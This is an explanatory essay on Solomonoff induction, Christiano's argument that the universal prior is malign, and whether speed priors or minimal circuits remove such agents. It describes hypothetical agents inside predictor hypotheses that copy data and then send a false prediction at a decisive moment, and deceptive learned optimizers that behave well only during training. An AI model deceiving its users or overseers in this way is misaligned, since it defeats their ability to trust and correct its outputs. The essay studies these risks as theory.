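# Whether speed priors and minimal circuits avoid the malign agents of the universal prior

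## Predicting with programs, and why computation might matter

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting a sequence of data using every computer program that could have produced it. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. The method gives shorter programs more weight, and its forecast is the weighted average of what the programs would print next. The weights form the universal prior, where "prior" means the probabilities assigned before any data arrive.

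No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but many theorists still treat it as the standard for what prediction would look like with unlimited computing power. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that machine-learning researchers regularly use it to help explain deep learning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has raised the worry that some short programs might describe whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could steer the forecast for their own purposes. Such programs would need an enormous amount of computation, which the universal prior does not penalize, so penalizing it might get rid of them. One version of this idea, a speed prior, gives a program less weight the longer it runs. The other picks the smallest circuit that performs the task instead of averaging over programs.

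### Averaging over predictors

We can compare three hypotheses about a string of zeros and ones: every bit is a fair coin flip, the bits alternate starting with 0, or every bit is 0. Their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The string 0101 has probability 1/16 under the first hypothesis, 1 under the second and 0 under the third. If this string arrives, we apply ordinary Bayesian updating and multiply each probability by its hypothesis's starting weight, which gives 1/32, 1/4 and 0. The alternating hypothesis then has 8/9 of the total weight and the coin hypothesis has 1/9, so the mixture predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability 17/18.

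Theorists commonly compare predictors by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, ten bits for 1/1024, and zero for certainty in the right answer. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their logarithms add, so a predictor's total loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string. The mixture above gave 0101 a probability of 9/32, a loss of about 1.83 bits. If the alternation goes on forever, the total loss approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it. This limit is minus the logarithm of 1/4, the weight that the alternating account had at the start.

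### Every program at once

Solomonoff's step was to put all programs into the pool. Fix a universal machine, meaning an idealized computer that can run any program written in some particular language of zeros and ones. A program's description length is the number of bits it takes up in that language, and its weight is 2 to the power of minus that length. Each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. The universal prior then gives a string x the probability

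M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) uses this form, but requires the machine to have read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. Otherwise the sum would count the same program repeatedly, with useless bits added to the end. The probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

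Why powers of two? Imagine feeding the machine coin flips. The chance that the first twenty flips spell out one particular twenty-bit program is 2^(−20), so M(x) is the chance that a machine running on random input prints something that begins with x. This reading also explains how a sum over programs can handle chance. Some programs, Troiani and Murfet point out, consist of code that goes on reading random bits and uses them to sample from a probability distribution. A biased coin has its place in the sum, next to the programs that print one fixed string. (Other programs stall and print nothing more, so M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Specialists call the result a semimeasure.)

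The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. K depends on the programming language, but any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing machines shifts K by at most a constant. That constant can be arbitrarily large, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large too.

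### The K-bit guarantee

Suppose that some program of K bits yields the true probabilities P for the data. Then, for every string x:

1. M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · P(x), because that program's contribution is part of the sum and the rest of the sum cannot be negative.
2. −log₂ M(x) ≤ K − log₂ P(x), taking logarithms and changing signs.
3. (total loss of M) − (total loss of P) ≤ K.

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most K bits, however long the data run. If K is 1,000, the average excess over a million predictions is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives this bound as K ln 2, the same quantity in natural logarithms.

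A simpler bound holds for data with no randomness. Whenever the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so it can make at most K such errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for the data is longer than the data, the mixture could get every bit wrong without exceeding this limit.

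The bound follows from the first line, and that step doesn't depend on program length. If 2^(−K) is replaced with any other positive weight w, the bound becomes −log₂ w. Sterkenburg proves the result in this general form and doubts that a preference for short programs has much to do with the method's success, since the proof only needs every candidate to have some weight. Someone who wants to penalize slow programs can therefore reweight all the candidates and keep a guarantee, though the bound loosens by one bit each time the penalty halves the true program's weight.

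The guarantee limits the predictor's total error but not when the errors occur. If twenty bits of the error bound remain, the mixture may at any later moment assign a probability of one in a million to something that then happens, without violating the bound. Two commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, an online essay from 2025, argued over this point for a mixture with a cutoff on running time. One held that a program with goals could wait as long as it liked before making the false prediction that served them. The other answered that the bound covers all the error the predictor will ever make. Both are right. Large errors have to be rare, but how much a rare error matters depends on what someone does with that prediction.

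The guarantee also applies to the exact mixture, and approximations can lose it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to M on average and still accumulate error proportional to 2^K in some environments of complexity K. M gives such an environment only about 2^(−K) of its weight, so bad forecasts there barely affect the average.

### What the definition leaves out

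The formula for M does not include running time. Two programs of equal length have equal weight, even if one prints its answer within a millisecond and the other first runs for 10^100 steps.

A slower program is sometimes shorter than a faster one. Mark Xu observes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that repeating an operation a huge number of times can take fewer bits to specify than repeating it a smaller number of times, if the huge number is easier to write down ("10^100" is shorter than "73,918,204,655,127"). His main example is a program that predicts what a certain person will type next. It could simulate that person and the surrounding room, the Earth, or the entire universe from the beginning of time. Simulating the universe takes by far the most computation, but the universe may well have simpler starting conditions than the Earth, so that program could be the shortest,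 even counting the extra bits needed to locate the typist.

M cannot be computed, partly because it counts programs no matter how long they run. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually print x. Sterkenburg also gives a more direct argument, taken from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, which incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step. So no computable predictor does well on every computable sequence. M does well on all of them, so it cannot be computable.

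One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that print x. Forecasts for the next bit are ratios of such sums. Sterkenburg shows that these estimates eventually converge, but more computing can move an estimate further from the true value, and there is no way to tell when this has stopped happening. Anyone who builds a real predictor therefore has to limit computation. Whether the limit could also make the predictor safer is a separate question.

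### Counting gates

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Wires lead from the inputs through the gates to the output and never loop back. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

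Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. The circuit

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

does it with four gates. The longest path goes through the inner AND, the NOT and the outer AND, so the depth is three. A more literal version, (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), takes five gates, and no circuit of these gates manages with three. So the four-gate version is a minimal circuit for this task. Size and depth can also come apart. Checking that four bits are all 1 takes three AND gates whether they form a chain or a tree, but the chain has depth three and the tree has depth two.

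A circuit's size measures the total amount of work, and its depth measures how long the work takes if all the gates can operate in parallel. Size measures computation because circuits can't contain loops. A loop in a program is written once and can run many times, but a circuit needs new gates for each pass. A straightforward translation of a ten-line program that runs for a billion steps would therefore have billions of gates.

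For larger tasks, a minimal circuit is the one with the fewest gates among those that reach a given score, such as a certain accuracy in predicting a person's behaviour. It can differ from the fastest program, because a program can look up one entry in a huge table and ignore the rest, while a circuit has to contain gates for the whole table. In the discussion under Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), a commenter argued that the two should be roughly equivalent, then withdrew the claim.

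### Agents inside a solution

In this literature, a consequentialist is an agent that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. The related notion of an optimizer is more mechanical. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which somebody designed to keep water in the bottle but which does no searching itself. A chess program does search, but its objective concerns only the board, so it is an optimizer but not a consequentialist in the worrying sense.

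A prior is malign if agents pursuing their own aims influence its predictions at moments that matter. "Malign" describes the whole mixture of programs, which contains such agents only in the sense that some of its programs would simulate them if run.

"Deceptive", by contrast, describes a single solution, one that performs well in training only as a means to some other goal and will act differently when that better serves the goal. A solution can have the wrong goal without being deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. It might come to seek red things instead of doors, and then fail in a maze with blue doors. A deceptive agent would head for the doors because doing so got it through training. Hubinger's essay on minimal circuits starts from this definition but broadens it to include any solution that generalizes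 in a way that produces a malign failure.

Christiano raised the issue of computation in a short 2018 post, *Open question*, which uses the word "daemon" for a consequentialist that happens to be motivated to predict well and may later stop. (Hubinger and colleagues replaced the term with "mesa-optimizer", partly because "daemon" makes the thing sound too human.) He was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and gave "too much compute" as the intuitive cause. He suspected that the problem would disappear under selection for computational efficiency alone.

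That suspicion raises the questions of whether penalizing programs for running time removes malign agents from the mixture, and whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. The first is a question of degree, since a time penalty could leave the agents in the mixture but with too little weight to matter. The second concerns a single circuit and has a yes-or-no answer for any given task. Christiano, who posed the second question, did not think it was very important in itself, because nearly all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity and so do not select for efficiency alone. He thought it worth working on because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, and because an answer might supply concepts for similar but harder problems.

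## How agents could capture the universal prior

Christiano set out his argument in a 2016 blog post, two years before he asked about circuits. Mark Xu retold it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, adding rough numbers and replies to objections. It has six steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes with rich physics.
2. Civilizations arise in some of those universes.
3. Some of the civilizations want influence in other universes.
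4. They control some part of their own universe that a short program could read out as its output.
5. They use it to reproduce the data that someone elsewhere is trying to predict with the universal prior.
6. At a decisive moment they send something else.

Nobody has to write these programs, because the universal prior includes every program. The danger depends on how long they are compared with the intended hypothesis, the program that models the data source with no agent steering the output. If the programs with agents are shorter, they have more weight, and the agents largely determine the forecast.

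### Universes in a few bytes

Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive, yet the patterns can become elaborate. Programmers who compete to write short code have produced versions between 6 and 96 bytes long, depending on the language. Xu takes the 6-byte version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

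The starting pattern is the least certain part of this estimate. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, both far simpler than a civilization. The argument can still hold if the figure is much larger, because the intended hypothesis also has to describe a universe and locate one particular sensor in it.

The inhabitants add nothing to the program's length, because they evolve when it runs. They also decide to switch from correct predictions to a false one, so a programmer doesn't have to write the switch into the code. This bears on an objection that Xu considers, that a program that switches must be longer than one that never does. The number of extra bits depends on how likely the agents are to switch. If one in a thousand of the histories that a program can generate from random input contains a civilization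 that follows the plan, singling out those histories takes about ten bits.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, AI researcher Cole Wyeth stresses that life in the other universe has to evolve. A program that explicitly defined intelligence would have no advantage over the intended hypothesis, which could use the same definition to help locate our sensor without describing a second universe.

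### Why they would bother

A civilization that discovers how simple its physics is can infer that its behaviour has some weight in the universal prior. If people in another universe use the prior to decide which program to run next, the civilization could try to make them run one that serves its values, or even one that recreates the civilization there.

Christiano imagines the civilization spending only a tiny fraction of its resources on this, or deciding at random to make the attempt with a probability of 1%. The second option reduces the attempt's weight in the prior by a factor of 100, which is only about seven bits (2^7 = 128).

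The attempt might still not be worth the computing power it takes. The agents have to find out where people use the prior and what those people observe, which could require simulating many universes in detail. They could use that computing power for things they value at home. Xu replies that the amount of computation needed is largely fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some civilizations will have far more computing power than others. Wyeth suspects that caring much about influencing every mathematically possible universe is a philosophical mistake, in which case advanced civilizations might see the mistake and lose interest.

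Civilizations with opposing aims might also expect to cancel each other out and so not try to influence the prediction. Xu's essay answers that a single simple universe could have most of the weight for any given decision, or that a hundred equally placed civilizations could each act with a probability of 1% or strike a bargain. Wyeth counts the bargain as a further obstacle, because these civilizations would have trouble reasoning about one another. If they did all try, cancellation would not make the prediction accurate. With half of their weight on 0 and half on 1, the mixture would give nearly even odds, whatever the intended hypothesis implied.

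### An output that nobody inside can see

Michael Cohen, another AI researcher, thinks the plan fails when the agents look for a channel through which to influence the output. What a program prints has no effect on the universe it simulates, so the inhabitants have no evidence about which part of their universe ends up in the output, or whether a given event there prints as a 0 or a 1. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one prints a 0. Cohen concludes that sensible agents could not steer the output with any precision and would not try. A program whose agents did try would need extra bits at each stage to make them act against their better judgement.

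Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know which program they are in. The same simulated universe occurs in many programs that differ only in what they print, and the agents' attempt succeeds in the programs that happen to read their signal from the right place in the right way. A program that reads the signal backwards would print the opposite of our data, so our first observation would rule it out, and the agents would lose only that program's weight in the prior.

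He adds that the intended hypothesis has the same difficulty, since nobody on Earth designed a camera to be easy for a short program to find. He supposes, for illustration, that one output rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe. An advanced civilization could arrange those events, and could also write the data in many places at once. I think this is a good answer to the claim that steering is impossible, but it leaves open how many bits the agents lose by guessing.

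The timing of the channel raises a similar problem. The simplest rule would read a cell from the first tick, long before any civilization exists to control it. But the intended hypothesis also has to start late, after someone builds the sensor. A late start can take few bits to specify if the number of ticks has a short description, or if the program waits for some unusual pattern before printing. Wyeth, crediting the researcher Abram Demski, still lists timing among the obstacles, because a very late time may take too many bits to specify, in which case life would have to evolve fairly quickly.

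### Copying the data, then changing it

To keep its weight, a program has to print every bit we have observed so far. In Christiano's plan, the civilization looks across universes for places where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision. It picks one at random, favouring important decisions and versions of the prior that give its own universe a high weight. It then works out what the observer there will see and prints that.

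In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether the civilization could simulate anyone whose predictions it could influence. A computer can't run the universal prior, so no computable universe contains anyone using it exactly, and agents inside a program can't simulate such a person. They could simulate someone using a practical approximation, but a practical predictor would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe, most of it irrelevant to the prediction, is very slow. On this view, the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and they have no influence over the fast substitutes they can reason about.

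A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. Ten experts who advise a government can each guess which signals the officials will trust without building a copy of the government. Christiano similarly has in mind a system that reasons abstractly about what the exact prior would predict and bases its decisions on that, without anyone running all the programs. This avoids the contradiction but adds an assumption about decision theory. The agents must see a reason to act in a certain way merely because someone elsewhere is working out how they would act. Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no agents reason like that.

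At the decisive moment, the agents accept losing some or all of their weight to make one false prediction. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under Xu's essay that the guarantee on total error must remove the agents' influence once there is enough data. Christiano answered that the agents could save their false predictions for important decisions on which we get no feedback. (The 2025 dispute over induction with a time limit concerned the same issue of timing.) Wentworth also noted that the guarantee can fail when the predictions affect the world, as they do if people act on them.

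### The comparison in bits

Wyeth reports a version of the argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai that makes the competing costs explicit. "Predictoria" is the universe in which someone uses the universal prior, and "Adversaria" is the one whose civilization wants to interfere. Dai assumes for simplicity that they have the same laws of physics and differ in their starting conditions. Writing K(A | B) for the number of bits needed to describe A once B is known, the two description lengths are:

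intended = K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(pointer to our sensor | laws and start)

rival = K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(pointer to its output | laws and start)

The rival's weight divided by the intended hypothesis's weight is 2^(intended − rival), where the exponent is the difference between their description lengths in bits. Adversaria's computers and plans add nothing to these lengths, because they develop from its laws and starting conditions. If the universes have different laws, each hypothesis's length includes the description of its own universe's laws.

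The following example, in which all figures are invented, splits the rival's pointer into three parts to show how much the agents' choices add to its length.

| What the hypothesis must specify | Intended (bits) | Rival (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 | 380 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 120 |
| Where to read the output | 500 | 450 |
| That the agents make the attempt | – | 10 |
| That they choose our data to copy | – | 30 |
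| Total | 1,000 | 990 |

The rival is ten bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight. Data doesn't change this ratio as long as both hypotheses print the same bits. Suppose that at the decisive moment the intended hypothesis prints 0 and the rival prints 1. If these were the only two programs, the mixture would predict 1 with a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 0 then arrives, the rival is eliminated and the mixture incurs about ten bits of log loss, well within the 1,000 bits of excess loss that the guarantee allows.

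Now suppose the rival needs 470 bits instead of 450 to specify where to read the output. Its total rises to 1,010 bits, and its share of the weight falls to about 0.1%. A change of less than 5% in one entry reverses the result, and nobody knows how to estimate any of the entries that precisely.

Dai also supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about as much weight as the original, so that together they outweigh it. Wyeth argues that a trillion simulations need not have a trillion times the weight of one. Singling out one of a trillion similar copies takes about 40 bits, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion, which cancels the gain from having so many. Extra copies help only if they make it easier for a short pointer to pick one out.

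The two also differ over what happens as time passes without interference. Wyeth points out that the rival has to specify when the agents will step in. Few moments have short descriptions, and those that do become rarer over time, so people in Predictoria should eventually learn that they are not in that kind of simulation. Dai's civilization could stop each simulation after its moment had passed and start another from an untouched copy. Wyeth thinks the threat would eventually fade, but slowly enough to affect decisions for many years.

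### The anthropic update

The agents need only 30 bits to choose our data, far fewer than the 500 that the intended hypothesis needs to find our sensor. The intended hypothesis has to pick out our sensor from everywhere the data could have come from, including the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. The agents can ignore such places, because their output matters only where someone consults the universal prior, in a version that gives their universe a high weight, about something important. Choosing among only those places takes fewer bits. Christiano calls this the anthropic update.

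Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, which would save 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, that saves another ten bits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the predictions of versions based on different programming languages converge with more data. But an important decision may come before they do. Xu therefore considers choosing the language at random, using precise details of history that agents elsewhere would need a lot of computation to reproduce. This might deprive them of the saving, unless they have enough computing power to simulate the history anyway.

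The universal prior gives no extra weight to programs that describe a world with someone making predictions in it, even though anyone who uses the prior knows they are using it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar omission in AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent interacts with its environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

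This omission changed Wyeth's mind. He used to think that if the universal prior implies we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it. He now thinks the prior may favour simulations for the bad reason that they explain why the data come from a predictor's sensors, a fact we already knew and didn't need to explain.

Cohen argues that a program could make the anthropic update without any agents. It would draw its predictions from the universal prior, restricted to data that matter to someone making a decision. It would make the same saving and would have no reason to turn on us. Christiano answers that describing the universal prior inside a program takes more bits than describing a simple universe. Cohen put rough numbers on the disagreement:

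| Step | Cohen's estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| Consequentialists emerge | 18 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40, later 25 |
| They decide to copy the updated prior | 15 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 |
| Total for the agents | 96, later 81 |
| A program that makes the update directly | 30 |

On the later figures, the direct program outweighs the agents by a factor of 2^51, so the forecast is safe. Christiano thought that a program looking for signals planted by agents would be shorter than one looking for important decisions. He was also surprised that Cohen allowed 20 bits for the two decisions, which implies that only one civilization in a million would make the attempt. Cohen was himself very uncertain, with a 50% range of 18 to 100 bits for the direct program.

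### Could the same thing happen without the universal prior?

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes an honest, superintelligent oracle. Humans ask it whether their president will later approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to their demands. The oracle expects the humans to win a war, but it reasons that advanced civilizations could easily run millions of simulations of an oracle facing a question like this, so it is probably in one of them. If more civilizations share the aliens' values than the humans', the simulators will probably reward surrender with a show of approval, so the oracle predicts that surrender will lead to approval.

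Matolcsi's version of the argument does not use the universal prior. Simulations outweigh the real case in it because there are so many of them, whereas in Christiano's version a single simulation can do so if it is easy to describe. Matolcsi thinks the main error is to ask for probabilities when expected value is what matters. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while one in a small simulation affects very little, so people should act mostly as if their situation were real, even if they think it probably isn't.

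The simpler argument avoids some objections about strange programs and output rules, but it needs a predictor that draws confident conclusions about the values of unseen simulators. If the universe is infinite, counting simulations no longer works, and the oracle must weigh them some other way. Matolcsi suggests using the universal prior, which again requires comparing description lengths.

Wyeth finds no obvious flaw in the logic of Christiano's argument, but thinks it relies on strong assumptions. Besides the requirements on Adversaria, Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria at all. Even if all these conditions hold, he doesn't expect Adversaria to have an overwhelming advantage, and he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much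 in realistic cases. He thinks there are other reasons to avoid a predictor that is far weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses.

### Which steps need free computation

A time penalty can affect only the steps that take a lot of computing. The short program has to run its universe until life evolves and a civilization then understands its own physics and gains control of a channel. Starting the output late may add only a few bits to the program's length, but the program still has to compute everything before that point. Copying our data could take the most computing, if the civilization has to simulate other universes to find the people who use the prior and learn what they observe.

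A penalty on running time wouldn't remove the agents' motive or hinder the final deception, since printing a 1 takes no longer than printing a 0. The prior would also still leave out the fact that someone is using it. The agents would need computation to exploit that omission, but they might manage with abstract reasoning instead of detailed simulation. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Xu's essay that such reasoning is enough, so the attack can work against speed priors too. The penalty would also apply to the intended hypothesis, whose running time can include simulating our universe from its beginning until someone switches on the sensor.

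## Ways to charge a program for computation

A penalty on running time lowers the weight of a program that simulates a universe. The size of the reduction depends on the exchange rate, which is the number of extra steps that a prior treats as equal to one extra bit of description length. Alignment researchers use "the speed prior" for several priors with very different exchange rates. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger applies the phrase to a class of priors that includes those on circuit size and depth.

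### Levin's cost

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed the most common way to combine length and time. If a program p takes t(p, x) steps to print a string x, its cost is

length(p) + log₂ t(p, x).

Kt(x), the Levin complexity of x, is the smallest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time among programs that print x. A program can always store x and copy it out, so Kt(x) is at most the length of x plus the logarithm of that length, plus a constant (*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, 2021). Most strings come close to this limit, since a random string of n bits almost certainly has a Kt of at least n − log n, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). For a million random bits, this means that almost certainly no program improves on plain storage by more than about 40 bits, apart from the constant.

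We take the logarithm of the time because one extra bit of program length delays a search as much as doubling the running time does. Suppose we are searching for a program that prints x and know neither its length nor its running time. There are twice as many 21-bit programs as 20-bit ones, so if we divide our time equally between the two lengths, each 21-bit program gets half as many steps. We therefore find a program of l bits that runs for t steps after roughly 2^l × t steps of searching, and the logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t.

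Levin's cost is also easier to find than Kolmogorov complexity. We can run all programs for longer and longer until x appears, and any program that hasn't produced x by then must have a higher cost. Length alone gives no such stopping point, because a shorter program that is still running might yet produce x.

### Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a prior based on this search in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), and in 2002 he published it under the name Speed Prior. The 2000 paper was about physics, and in it he asked which histories of the universe are likely if a computer is generating all of them. He postulated that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

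His procedure, FAST, modifies Levin's search. (In a later paper, Schmidhuber notes that Levin attributes similar ideas to Adleman.) It works in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Take every program of at most i bits.
2. Run each one from the beginning for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 10, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
3. Write down what each program prints, then go on to the next phase, where every program gets twice as many steps.

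A program first prints x in the phase whose number is its Levin cost, rounded up. The Speed Prior gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i) and adds up the programs that succeed in it:

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over programs p that print x in phase i).

Suppose a 3-bit program needs 20 steps to print x and a 5-bit program needs 4. The 5-bit program first succeeds in phase 7, where it gets exactly 4 steps. The 3-bit program gets only 16 steps in that phase, so it first succeeds in phase 8. Both also succeed in every later phase. Summed over all phases, the 5-bit program contributes 2^(−11) and the 3-bit program 2^(−10), so the slower program has twice the weight.

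Schmidhuber's second procedure, GUESS, makes the reason easier to see. It tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then runs the machine, tossing the coin again whenever the machine needs another bit of its program and halving the budget each time. A longer program is less likely because the coin has to produce more correct bits and because the initial budget has to be large enough to leave steps after more halvings.

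Schmidhuber used this prior to predict that the probability of our universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n). He also predicted that events that look random, such as radioactive decay, must follow some hidden pattern that a short and fast program generates, because true noise would take too much computation.

### Counting length once

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote Schmidhuber's definition as a sum over programs. A program first contributes in a phase numbered about length + log₂ t, where its share is 2^(−phase) × 2^(−length). Later phases only double this. Up to a constant factor, then,

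S(x) = the sum of 2^(−2 × length(p)) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

They also proposed a variant, S_Kt, that counts length once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x) over the same programs.

In the example above, S_Kt gives the 3-bit program a weight of 1/160 and the 5-bit program 1/128, so it reverses the order. One extra bit of length lowers a program's weight as much as doubling its running time in S_Kt, and as much as quadrupling it in Schmidhuber's prior. Demski writes in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) that thinking twice as long carries the same penalty as one extra bit, which fits S_Kt.

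Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt shares two properties with the original. First, everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a total probability of at most 1/t. Second, if some program prints the first n bits of the data within f(n) steps, programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) eventually lose all influence. The second property doesn't cover programs that are slower by only a constant factor. A program that always takes a trillion times as long as its rival has a penalty of 40 bits, however much data there is.

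The universal prior's guarantee also holds for S_Kt, with an extra term for running time. If a program of K bits prints the true data in t steps, S_Kt gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−K)/t, so its total log loss is at most K + log₂ t. Suppose K is 1,000 and the program takes n² steps to print n bits. After a million predictions, the limit is about 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 for the universal prior. But if the running time doubled with every new bit, the limit would rise by one bit per prediction, which is no better than random guessing.

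For data with some randomness, Filan and colleagues count expected losses, where each prediction loses between 0 and 1. If a computer can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time (within some fixed power of n steps), the loss of S_Kt exceeds L, the loss of a predictor that knows those probabilities, by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. They found no useful bound of this kind for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect that none holds. A program that reproduces noisy data must encode the noise in its own bits, and Schmidhuber's prior counts those bits twice. On data that a program generates in polynomial time without randomness, both priors make only logarithmically many errors.

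Unlike the universal prior, both of these priors can be approximated by a computer as closely as we like, but not in polynomial time. This follows from Putnam's argument again, with a time limit added. Any predictor that runs in polynomial time fails on some sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, and both priors provably learn such sequences.

Schmidhuber's version is much easier to approximate. After k phases of FAST, the remaining programs can add at most 2^(−k) to his sum, but they can add up to 2/(k + 1) to S_Kt, because there are so many long programs that might run for little longer than it takes to read them. With this method, 27 phases are enough to calculate a probability of one in a million to within 1% for Schmidhuber's prior, but S_Kt needs 200 million, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the last.

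### What a step costs

With a weight of 1/t, running for a thousand times as many steps reduces a program's base-2 log weight by about ten bits, and running for a billion times as many reduces it by about 30. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations since it began. A program that ran for that many steps would lose about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. For comparison, Xu suggested that a universe-simulating program might be 10 to 1,000 bytes long.

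Lloyd counts operations that the universe's own particles perform, and an ordinary computer may need far more steps to reproduce them. Hubinger points out that quantum mechanics is hard to simulate. If the number of steps doubles with each particle added to the simulation, each particle adds another bit to the penalty, and the penalty for a universe like ours becomes prohibitive. The 400-bit figure suits a universe that a computer can simulate step by step, like the Game of Life.

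The penalty applies to the total running time, so a program that takes 10^120 steps to print its first bit loses the 400 bits at once. If it then prints quickly, the next trillion predictions add almost nothing to the penalty.

We can make the penalty steeper by using a weight of 1/t², which adds two bits each time the running time t doubles, or about 800 bits for 10^120 steps. A linear penalty is much steeper. It adds one bit per step, so 10^120 steps add 10^120 bits. Even a program that runs for a million steps would get less weight than one that finishes at once and is half a million bits longer. Complexity theorists use a measure of this kind called KT, which *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) defines as the length of a description plus the time the machine needs to work out any single bit of the string from it.

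Another way is to put a hard limit on running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines a string's K^t as the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps, so running time matters only if it exceeds the limit. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) does the reverse and looks for the fastest program among those of nearly minimal length.

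Filan and colleagues compare their prior, S_Kt, with a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which sets limits on program length and running time in advance. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee only holds for data that fit within those limits. S_Kt needs no preset limits and covers every polynomial, but it is far too slow to run.

The table compares two invented programs that print the same data. One is 1,000 bits long and takes 10^12 steps, while the other is 500 bits long but takes 10^120 steps.

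| Version | Cost in bits | Longer, faster program | Shorter, slower program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | length | 1,000 | 500 |
| S_Kt | length + log₂ t | 1,040 | 899 |
| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | 2 × length + log₂ t | 2,040 | 1,399 |
| Weight of 1/t² | length + 2 × log₂ t | 1,080 | 1,297 |
| Linear penalty | length + t | about 10^12 | about 10^120 |
| Limit of 10^15 steps | length, if within the limit | 1,000 | excluded |

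S_Kt reduces the slow program's advantage from 500 bits to 141. Schmidhuber's prior increases it to 641 bits, because it doubles the 500-bit advantage from length and subtracts only 359 bits for time. So a prior can penalize every program for running longer and still favour a short, slow program more than the universal prior does. Favouring the faster program requires a steeper time penalty or a hard limit.

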